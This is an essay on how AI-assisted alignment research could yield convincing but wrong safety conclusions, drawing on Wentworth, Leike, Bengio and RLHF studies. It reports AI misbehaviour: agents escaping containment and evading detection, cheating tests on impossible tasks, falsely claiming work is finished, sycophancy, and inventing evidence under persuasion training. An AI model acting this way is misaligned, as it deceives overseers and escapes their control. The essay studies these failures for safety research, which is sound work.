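# Convincing but mistaken AI-assisted alignment research during a period of tool AI

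## Using AI tools to solve alignment, and how that could fail unnoticed

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. How to do this for systems far more capable than people is still an open problem. One plan is to keep AI systems as tools for a while, use them to work out how to make later, more autonomous systems safe, and build those systems only after that work has succeeded. This plan could fail unnoticed if the tools produce results that look right but are wrong, and researchers accept them without adequate checks. A developer might then build a dangerous system while believing it to be safe.

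A developer might want its models to admit failure instead of claiming success. Researchers give a model coding tasks that have no solution and count how often it reports having finished. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of this sort from OpenAI, in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Suppose the researchers change the training, run the test again, and the figure falls to 1%. The developer has learned something about impossible coding tasks, but it wanted to know whether the model will be honest in general, including about things people cannot check and in situations where a lie could do great damage. Nobody can safely stage those situations to find out. The test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property people care about. Much alignment research consists of judging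 how much a proxy reveals about the property, and researchers have no known answers to check those judgments against.

### Tools, agents and the tool period

The idea of relying on tools goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It criticised the institute, a charity that wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI with goals close enough to human ones that it would improve the world and not wreck it. Karnofsky thought the charity had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Tools and agents can both calculate, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and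 shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

Karnofsky argued that such a tool has no aim of its own, so there is no reason to expect it to deliberately deceive its users. It might still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He expected a very intelligent tool to be so helpful in thinking through Friendly AI that all earlier work on the problem would be moot.

However, Karnofsky also imagined the charity's theorists producing a safety argument they believed airtight and having 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. If they then switched on their AI, Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback from experience. The same objection applies if a tool writes the argument, since the same people would check it and the decision to switch on the AI would still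 rest on their judgment. Karnofsky's answer was that a tool would give people a clear view of its reasoning and let them run safe experiments before they built an agent. That answer depends on people being able to follow the reasoning, and on the experiments being informative about whether the agent would be safe.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), of the charity Karnofsky had criticised, doubted that people could follow a tool AI's reasoning. The true explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue considers a move best is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences. Similarly, if a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that after taking a dozen such answers on faith, users would ask for a tool whose answers they could understand.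 He thought this would create other problems, because a program that selects explanations for their effect on the reader can end up selecting false ones. A laboratory could make the protein and check how it folds, but there is no comparable test for a claim about how to control an AI system that nobody has built yet.

The most developed current version of the idea is Scientist AI, a design by the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. It claims that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers it describes, so removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. The design removes goal-directedness and severely limits affordances. One component generates causal theories that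 would explain the observed data. Another takes a question and a candidate answer and computes the answer's probability given those theories. The system keeps no memory between queries.

One use they foresee is helping human scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They would rather not ask an agent, because it might insert code with back doors that its users could not detect. LawZero, which Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, is building an AI of this honest kind to serve as a check on other systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

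All of this concerns whether the system has motives of its own, and the group explicitly treats ordinary error as a separate matter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that the right sort of training will very rarely produce a dangerous system. The argument covers harms that require many false answers to fit together, which is unlikely to happen by chance. It does not cover harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes". An honest system, in their sense, reports the probability that its evidence and starting assumptions support, but the evidence may be thin or the assumptions bad. One wrong answer about whether an alignment method works could be such a mistake. Reporting a probability still helps, because a tool that gave its own conclusion a 60% chance of being true would mislead people less than one that wrote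 everything in the same confident prose. Bengio and colleagues also argue that with enough computation the system will hardly ever be confident where its evidence does not warrant it.

A tool period would turn this preference for tools into a policy under which developers would deliberately limit AI to tools for a time, and only later build or release autonomous agents. The essay *Keep the Future Human* goes further and calls on governments to close the "gates" to smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI. It proposes powerful, trustworthy tools as the alternative.

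None of this describes 2026, when most leading AI systems work as agents. Companies build agents deliberately because users want them and investors are excited about them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), on the website If Anyone Builds It. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described months of incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to evade detection. In one case, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

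In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone can turn a question-answering system into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach some goal, doing that, and including the outcome in the next question. A period of tool AI would therefore require people to keep using AI only as a tool. Nobody is doing that now, so much of the recent evidence about AI-assisted research comes from agents. Evidence about faults in what the AI writes also applies to tools, but evidence about faults in what it does applies much less.

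### A minimal viable product for alignment

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, gave an argument for expecting AI help to be enough, which later writers have taken up. *Alignment MVP* (Leike, 2022) borrows the start-up term "minimal viable product", meaning the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. People may be unable to solve alignment once and for all, but in Leike's view they don't need to try. They need an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning a more capable one. The better methods this research produces can then be used to align the next system, and so on.

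The first such system could be useful without being cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Leike also finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of a good one, so a researcher might draw 100 ideas from a language model, or a million, and keep the best. That would relieve what Leike saw as the main bottleneck, a shortage of talented people. The proposal fits a tool period well because a system can be very helpful for alignment research without contact with the real world or the open internet, although Leike did not tie it to such a period. OpenAI took up a version of the plan in 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set out to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, within four years. Leike discussed this plan in AXRP's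 *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since defended the plan more carefully in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He sets the bar at AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research as well as top human experts. Building that is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build the AI researcher first and have its help with all later work. And they might be able to build the AI researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith also argues that if AI is accelerating the development of more capable AI while safety work depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

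These are good arguments that AI help widens what people can achieve. They do not settle what people might wrongly think they have achieved. Leike came close to the issue in remarking that if humans cannot evaluate alignment proposals, even with AI assistance, this will obstruct the adoption of human proposals too. That assumes people who cannot evaluate a proposal will hold back from adopting it. They may adopt it anyway, especially if it reads well and they need an answer. (Whether the plan is worth following despite this risk is a separate question.)

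### Three ways to end up without a solution

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways in which automated alignment research could fail.

AI-assisted alignment research could fail to find a method that holds up, and everyone would know it. That would be a bad outcome, but the people in charge could still decide to wait, and if they pressed on, they would know they had no reliable method.

A scheming AI, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, could sabotage alignment research to advance that objective.

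Or the researchers responsible could review an unsound result, believe it, and act on it in good faith. A result is unsound if its conclusion does not hold for the system people are relying on it to make safe. The phrase "convincing but mistaken alignment research" refers only to this case.

"Good faith" describes the people, and the tool itself may still have many flaws. For instance, training may have made it sycophantic, so that it mostly produces arguments for whatever idea its user already likes. Bengio and colleagues reasonably count sycophancy in language models as a form of misalignment, but a sycophantic tool need not be scheming, so its flattering arguments belong with the honest mistakes. (Why a tool's mistakes should tend to be convincing needs a separate explanation.) The distinction between sabotage and honest mistakes also matters for defence, because proof that an AI has no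 hidden objective would rule out sabotage but would not show that any particular thing it wrote is true.

### Wentworth's scenario

The best-known account of the good-faith failure is in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The essay objects to AI control, a research programme that tries to prevent disaster even from AI systems that scheme. Wentworth thought most of the danger lay elsewhere and told a story to show where.

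A company builds an AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. Its alignment team sets the AI to work on aligning superintelligence. The AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, output that looks fine at first glance but does not solve the problem. The team has no good way to discover this, because it has experience only with present-day systems. Testing a solution properly would mean building a superintelligence, which could be fatal if the solution is wrong. So the team concludes that it has solved the problem, and the company implements the supposed solution and lets its AI improve itself rapidly. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late to correct it.

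In several of the variants Wentworth lists, an obvious precaution fails. Researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal, and get arguments that sound good to them but have lethal gaps, because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution. Someone probes the AI and correctly concludes that it is not scheming, but that doesn't make its proposals work. Someone else devises a test to tell slop from real progress, but the test doesn't measure what they think it does. In another variant, the team's solution may be sound, but a large organisation builds a cruder version of it.

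Wentworth calls this the median way that things go fatally wrong. He bases that on judgement, extrapolating from how AI companies behave today, and gives no calculation. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied under the post that it was a reasonable statement of the limits of control research but a very unconvincing reason to give such research less than, say, 20% of all effort on safety. About eight months later, Wentworth observed that neither of them had really argued the underlying question of how likely early systems are to scheme and how hard that would be to fix. So the two disagree about the relative size of the risks. Shlegeris did not deny that a team could fool itself in the way Wentworth describes, and said that getting useful research out of AI that is not scheming was worth working on.

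Hardly anything in the story requires an agent, and a tool that only answered questions could fill the AI's role. The AI supplies text, and people read it, believe it, build something, and start the self-improvement at the end.

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out this worry systematically. They argue that automating alignment research could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, and so lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI by accident, even if none of the AI systems doing the research is scheming. They think this could happen mainly because alignment research is full of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect reviewers to miss errors on such tasks, and errors in AI-generated work will probably be harder to spot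 than errors in human work. Even if each finding is correct, people or AI systems may combine the findings wrongly and become far too confident. The paper is about agents, but in the early stage it describes, humans choose the research directions and put together the final assessment, as they would in a period of tool AI.

### Four links in a chain

For the failure to run its full course, four things have to happen. The honesty test can serve as an illustration.

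The first is that the tool makes an error. Suppose a new training method teaches a model to recognise impossible coding tasks but makes it no more honest elsewhere. False reports of success fall from 29% to 1%, so the tool wrongly concludes that the method makes models honest, and recommends it.

Next, the error passes review. The reviewers find no bugs in the code, and when they rerun the test they get 1% again. Every number in the write-up is right. The mistake is in the conclusion drawn from the 1%, and reviewers have only their own judgement to check that inference.

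Then somebody combines the result with others into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence of safety. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they all rely on the same unexamined assumption, and a reader who misses this will be overconfident. A serious failure may therefore begin at this step, even if none of the papers is faulty.

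Last, people act on the assessment before anyone discovers its errors. Most sciences survive their mistakes because they correct them in time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, and the field gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Nobody came to harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to explain why alignment researchers cannot count on the same process. An overly optimistic assessment may lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone has found the error.

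Breaking any one of the four links would prevent the disaster, at least for an error that has to pass through all of them. A tool period should help most with the last link, because it gives people time before anyone acts on the results. How much it helps depends on what they can learn in that time. They could try their methods on weaker systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that such tests are reliable for models below human level, where researchers can still judge whether a technique has worked. But the methods may not carry over to systems above human level, which the tool period is supposed to prepare for.

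## How an AI tool comes to write convincing mistakes

Most mistakes by research tools do little harm because somebody notices them. A tool period goes wrong if the remaining mistakes are ones people don't notice. There are four reasons to expect this from AI tools, and none requires the AI to have a hidden goal. First, language models learn by imitating human writing, including flawed research. Second, developers then train them on human approval, which removes the errors that raters can see and leaves the rest. Third, the same training makes models agree with their users. Fourth, users keep the drafts that persuade them.

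### Imitating the research people have written

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. When asked for an alignment paper, it writes something like the alignment papers in its training data, so the quality of its paper depends a lot on theirs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that at any given moment the field's work could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that people may be unable to tell which. Most people who write about the luminiferous aether today say that it doesn't exist, and a model learns that too. If alignment research contains a mistake of similar size, no later text corrects it yet, so the model will learn both the mistake and the confident tone in which people wrote it down.

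A pure predictor can be as good as a competent alignment researcher and still write something worse without noticing. If a prompt reads like the start of a weak paper, the most likely continuation is the rest of a weak paper, even if the same model could write an excellent one from a better prompt. Predicting that continuation doesn't require working out what a better researcher would have written.

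Some mistakes will be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues call these "alien" mistakes, and expect reviewers to struggle with them because people rarely make them. Their example is an AI that writes a test for scheming and saves it as `scheming_test.py`, so that the model under test can learn from the file name that it is being tested. A tool that drafted the code for a person to run could make the same mistake. This one is easy to fix once spotted, but others may be harder to spot, because models can sometimes recognise from subtle clues who wrote a text. A model might therefore recognise a test that looks natural to a reviewer.

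Imitation does not fully explain these mistakes. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski described asking models for proofs and getting plausible arguments that at some step assumed what they were meant to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled Demski for a little while, and the errors in proofs from OpenAI's o1 took longer to find. Models have since become much better at mathematics, but this kind of failure is still interesting. Most published proofs consist of valid steps, so a good imitator ought to write valid steps and then fail to reach the conclusion. These models instead reached the conclusion through an invalid step. Demski suspected that later training was teaching them to be convincing.

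### Training on human approval

That later training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, a wrong answer that looks convincing may get a high rating. Developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its earlier output, because otherwise it may produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. This penalty should do little to prevent a fluent paper with one bad inference, since such a paper is well within the normal range of text.

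Suppose a model makes 100 errors, raters notice 80 of them, and training removes those 80. The work is much better, but similar reviewers will catch none of the 20 errors that remain, whereas before they would have caught 80%. So even if training adds no new errors, a reviewer's past success rate can become a poor guide to how well they will do now.

Worse, training might also teach a model new ways of being convincing when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one made for the task and one based on general user preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators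 in a pilot had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests of their own.

Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more when they judged correctly, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after the training.

Training barely improved the models at either task, yet evaluators approved of their work more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent and used invented statistics or quotations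 chosen to fit. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code behind these results and found a serious problem, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training code cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer held enough information to answer the question, and the reward models did not get the text at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded good.

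Chandna and colleagues fixed this for the general reward model, using a newer language model, and accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had milder faults of the same kind, but they would be somewhat surprised if those explained most of the effect there. A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes the original team's reply that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that real raters have no time to read long sources either.

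So the study does not establish that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it does suggest when that might happen. Training taught the model to answer correctly when both it and the reward model had the text, but taught the original model to be persuasive when the text was missing. Many of the most important questions in alignment are more like the case with the missing text, because neither the tool nor the rater can look up the answer. One example is whether a low rate of false reports on impossible coding tasks means that a model is honest. Even this reading is somewhat uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues restored the main faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

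Later studies that used other methods support the same conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of its answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. The study also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. All four became more common on a benchmark about recommending products. On a benchmark of political questions, the increases were much smaller, between about 4% and 10%.

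Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models purely to persuade. A model played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. An AI juror reported how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for raising that likelihood. Against a sceptical juror, the models invented about one claim per trial at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, but the reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones.

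The researchers also asked the models, outside the role of prosecutor, whether the invented claims were true facts about the case. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted the same false claims as true. Some of the inventions were therefore honest errors in the sense that the model could not identify them as false even when nothing depended on its answer. Training a model to recognise invented evidence made it almost perfect at doing so, but did little to reduce its use of misleading tactics. Penalising the tactics themselves cut their use by more than half, and reduced coercive language more than distortion of the facts.

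The experiment shows that a model can come to write falsehoods, and fail to recognise them, just because it was rewarded for being believed rather than for being right. We can infer little about real tools from the size of the effect, because nobody trains a research assistant purely to persuade and no human jurors took part.

### Arguing for the user's own idea

When a researcher shows an AI tool an idea and asks what it thinks, the tool's conclusion can be fixed in advance, because models tend to be sycophantic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the research on this. In human ratings that Anthropic had collected, raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for such preferences sometimes made responses less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become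 too flattering to be reliable.

Suppose the team with the honesty test believes its training method makes models honest in general, and asks a tool whether this is plausible. A sycophantic tool gives five reasons why it is. If a sceptical colleague had asked why the method would fail to generalise, the same tool would have given five reasons for that. All ten reasons may be true. One of the studies in the same summary found that models similarly took either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given. The fault lies in what each answer leaves out, so a reviewer who checks every sentence will find nothing wrong.

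Human colleagues also flatter each other, but a team usually includes someone who dislikes an idea and has to be persuaded before work on it goes ahead. If each member consults a tool that agrees with whoever is asking, the sceptic may get good arguments against the idea while everyone else becomes surer of it. Perhaps more likely, people will stop asking the sceptic, because they already have what feels like an independent opinion.

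Asking the tool for criticism is probably a good habit, but it does not fully solve the problem. A tool that produces objections on request will produce them for good ideas as well as bad ones. The researcher still has to judge which objections are serious, and this is the same judgement they wanted help with.

### Asking again until a draft persuades

The last route would exist even if the tool had no bias towards convincing people. Arguments that merely sound good are easier to find than real solutions, as Wentworth points out in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Wentworth gave no numbers, but some made-up ones make the point clearer.

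Suppose a researcher asks an AI tool to solve a hard alignment problem and keeps asking until a draft convinces them. One draft in 10,000 is sound, and every sound draft convinces the researcher. One draft in 100 is unsound but convincing. Out of a million drafts, about 100 would be sound and 10,000 would be unsound but convincing. The researcher would accept a draft after about 99 attempts on average, and the chance that it is sound would be 100 in 10,100, or about 1%, even though the researcher rejects 99% of unsound drafts.

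If *s* is the share of drafts that are sound and *f* is the researcher's false acceptance rate, the chance that the first convincing draft is unsound is *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + *s*).

| Situation | Drafts that are sound | False acceptance rate | Chance that the first convincing draft is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99% |
| Same problem, more careful researcher | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 91% |
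| Same problem, better tool | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| Better tool and more careful researcher | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Easy problem | 1 in 2 | 1% | 1% |

The bottom row may be the most important. A researcher who has found the tool's convincing answers to be right 99% of the time on easy problems will, with the same skill and care, be wrong 99% of the time on the hard problem. The researcher can't foresee this from experience with the tool, because the change is in the share of sound drafts, which nobody can observe directly.

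Researchers usually tell the tool what is wrong with a draft and have it revise the draft, rather than starting again. This is better if the revision repairs the fault, but a revision can also hide it. Either way, the researcher has one fewer objection. After enough rounds the researcher has none left, whether or not the draft is sound. Raters do much the same to a model in training, but here it happens within one conversation and fits the draft to one person's blind spots.

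A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* objected that an AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well, so its ideas for making AI more capable should be slop too, and it could not drive the rapid self-improvement that Wentworth fears. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether such an idea has an immediate benefit, and discard it if not. In the table's terms, the test replaces the researcher and has a much lower false acceptance rate. Long-term effects, such as whether an AI stays safe as it grows more capable, are harder to test.

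The commenter also doubted that it matters whether an AI fails by writing slop or by admitting that it doesn't know, since people will build superintelligence anyway. Demski agreed that this was a significant point, because the case for worrying about slop depends on "I don't know" being a much better answer. It would be much better during a tool period, because people would already have agreed to wait, and "I don't know" would give them a reason to keep waiting.

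### What people see in current models

Ryan Greenblatt described how this looks in practice in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The account rests mostly on Greenblatt's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often as agents working alone for long periods. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. They almost never volunteered that they might have got something wrong. In Greenblatt's judgement, AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well.

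In one case, AI systems built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions were useless because they gave away one of the intermediate answers. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, yet it identified the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues. This could just as well happen with a tool that only answers its user.

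Greenblatt does not think the models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal or sabotaging the work. More likely, training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded apparent success and left the models with a jumble of habits that make work look successful. This is one person's experience, from what Greenblatt says were unusually hard tasks and unusually long autonomous runs. Other people reported less overselling from OpenAI's Codex. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it very likely to persist where checking is hardest and experts often disagree.

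Developers publish figures for a related behaviour in their models' system cards. In section 1's example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29% of impossible coding tasks. Anthropic instead measures how often a model tries to cheat the tests on such tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7. For earlier models, the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives rates of 45% for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rate to 25% for Opus 4.5, 37.5% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Mythos Preview and 12.5% for Opus 4.7.

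By default, three successive versions of Opus did no better than one another, although the newest responded best to the instruction. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a small number of trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. A tool could produce the same sort of cheat, since it only has to draft a program that passes the tests without doing the task.

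Overselling is easier to catch when the result can be measured. Suppose a tool proposes a new training method, a person runs the experiments, and the method achieves only a small part of the hoped-for gain. If the tool writes this up as a success, a reader can compare the write-up with the measured gain. If the write-up claimed instead that a method makes models honest, the reader might have no measurement to compare it with.

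### Honest mistakes and lack of effort

These examples mix two kinds of failure, which can be difficult to tell apart in practice. Sometimes a model could have done better or pointed out the problem but didn't, and sometimes its best answer is wrong. Greenblatt adds that models often seem to barely try on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual work and writing, probably for partly separate reasons.

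Lack of effort is a nuisance, but it leaves traces. There are skipped steps, vague passages and odd excuses, and someone who compares the result with the request will find many of them. A direct question often helps, as it did with the faulty data. So does an instruction. If telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat lowers the rate from 45% to 12.5%, most of the cheating was not due to inability. (These remedies are imperfect. Greenblatt made agents state that they had completed the whole task before they could stop, and sometimes they made the statement falsely.)

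An honest mistake leaves fewer traces because nothing is missing from the work. The tool followed every step of the request, and if the user asks whether there are any problems, it answers that there are none because it can detect none. Asking it to try harder may produce a longer and better defence of the same conclusion. The models that Wei and colleagues trained are a small example, since they confirmed some of the things they had made up when questioned about them.

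Looking inside the model may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. The probe scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It did not do much better than guessing on the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. A model that is merely mistaken may have no internal sign of deceit.

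Getting models to put in more effort could therefore make the remaining problem less visible. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their models from skipping work and making excuses, and they will probably succeed for the most part. Users will then see fewer of the failures that used to make them cautious. The models could still reach honest but mistaken conclusions about alignment, which customers rarely complain about.

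### What remains when the AI is only a tool

Keeping AI as a tool would remove some of these dangers. If a system really has no goals of its own, it has no reason to sabotage alignment research, and researchers can treat a flaw in its work as an accident. A tool also cannot act unsupervised. In another of Greenblatt's examples, an agent ran a script to set up some machines, and the script printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. With a tool, the user would have run the script and seen the errors.

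A model that answers only on request still keeps what it learned from flawed papers and from raters who missed mistakes. An ordinary chat assistant is a tool in this sense and has all four problems. A design like Bengio's Scientist AI might do better, because it is meant to report how probable an answer is, whether or not the user would like it. That should help against sycophancy and the pull toward answers that win approval. But a researcher could still reword a question or change an assumption until the probability came out high.

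## Whether checking alignment research is easier than producing it

If people could reliably pick out an AI tool's convincing mistakes, the mistakes would do little harm. Some researchers expect this to be fairly easy, because in most fields it is easier to judge a piece of work than to produce it. Others think that alignment is an exception, and that checking will hold the field up even after AI has made research cheap to produce. Their argument has four premises:

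1. AI tools will produce far more alignment research than people could produce themselves.
2. Some of it will be unsound, and much of the unsound part will look sound.
3. On the most important questions, no experiment or automatic test will separate sound results from unsound ones before somebody has to rely on them, so people will have to use their judgement.
4. Human judgement on these questions is unreliable.

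If all this is right, faster research does not by itself bring a solution closer, because nobody knows which results to build on. The optimists mostly accept that AI will write a lot of research and that some of it will be misleading. But they think human judgement, with AI help, is good enough, and that experiments can settle more questions in alignment than the pessimists think.

### The case that checking is easier

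In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argues that people can spend their time evaluating alignment research if AI writes most of it, and that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields.

The simplest examples are puzzles. It may take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check in seconds that 83 and 97 work. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Leike finds the same gap in everyday life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and managers can judge an employee's work in much less time than it took to do.

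Peer review is the closest example to alignment research. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviewers might spend a combined 12 hours reviewing it. Yet when the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, and 94% of the time for the most highly rated papers.

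Agreement between NeurIPS review committees is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it looks. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Researchers can separately measure how often reviewers catch real errors.

Leike also gave some exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of dietary supplements can't test them without expensive laboratory equipment, and many products don't contain what their makers claim. Leike was also unsure how much easier evaluation is when people get no feedback from the real world. For example, if a piece of code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Leike claimed that the examples from other fields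 are strong evidence that the principle holds for alignment research, but not that they prove it. In the same essay, Leike wrote that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, so evaluating such work seems more like evaluating supplements than smartphones.

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and is one of the most optimistic people in this debate, made the claim even more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. Christiano called verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", based on practical experience of research and development. But Christiano also expected that companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and so would not have to solve it. Christiano therefore thought that the usual check, seeing what works, would be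 weak for some of the highest-level questions, and that people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer them.

### Where the puzzle analogy breaks down

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth pointed out a flaw in the analogy to NP. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy shows only that checking is easier than solving for problems where checking is easy. For a case where checking is harder, Wentworth gave the example of computer programs that eventually stop running. Such programs are easy to write, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

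In the discussion below the post, Christiano replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. If you ask for a program that stops and receive one you can't understand, you can reject it and ask for a plainer one. Similarly, if you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is barely over, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Another commenter suggested demanding a proof along with each program. Leike recommended much the same policy for alignment. If an AI's code relies on a number being prime and the AI can't show that it is, evaluators should reject the code, even though the AI may be right.

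Requiring an argument that reviewers can follow seems a good policy, and it would deal with results that are obviously obscure. It does less against convincing mistakes, because a reviewer can follow every step of a mistaken argument without noticing the error.

Wentworth thought that checking gets hard when a claim has to hold in every possible case, or when something is selecting for answers that fool the checker. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegation doesn't require perfection. To discourage fraud, for example, reviewers need only a meaningful chance of catching it. That is reasonable for fraud, since the risk of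 getting caught deters people, but it can't prevent a tool's unintentional errors.

Christiano's best argument is that it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but quite easy to confirm a flaw that somebody else has pointed out. So AI systems could search for flaws, and people would only have to confirm them. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases even if these were common. Christiano suggested looking for such cases in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. If experts can't agree whether a program has a flaw, somebody can settle the matter by breaking into it.

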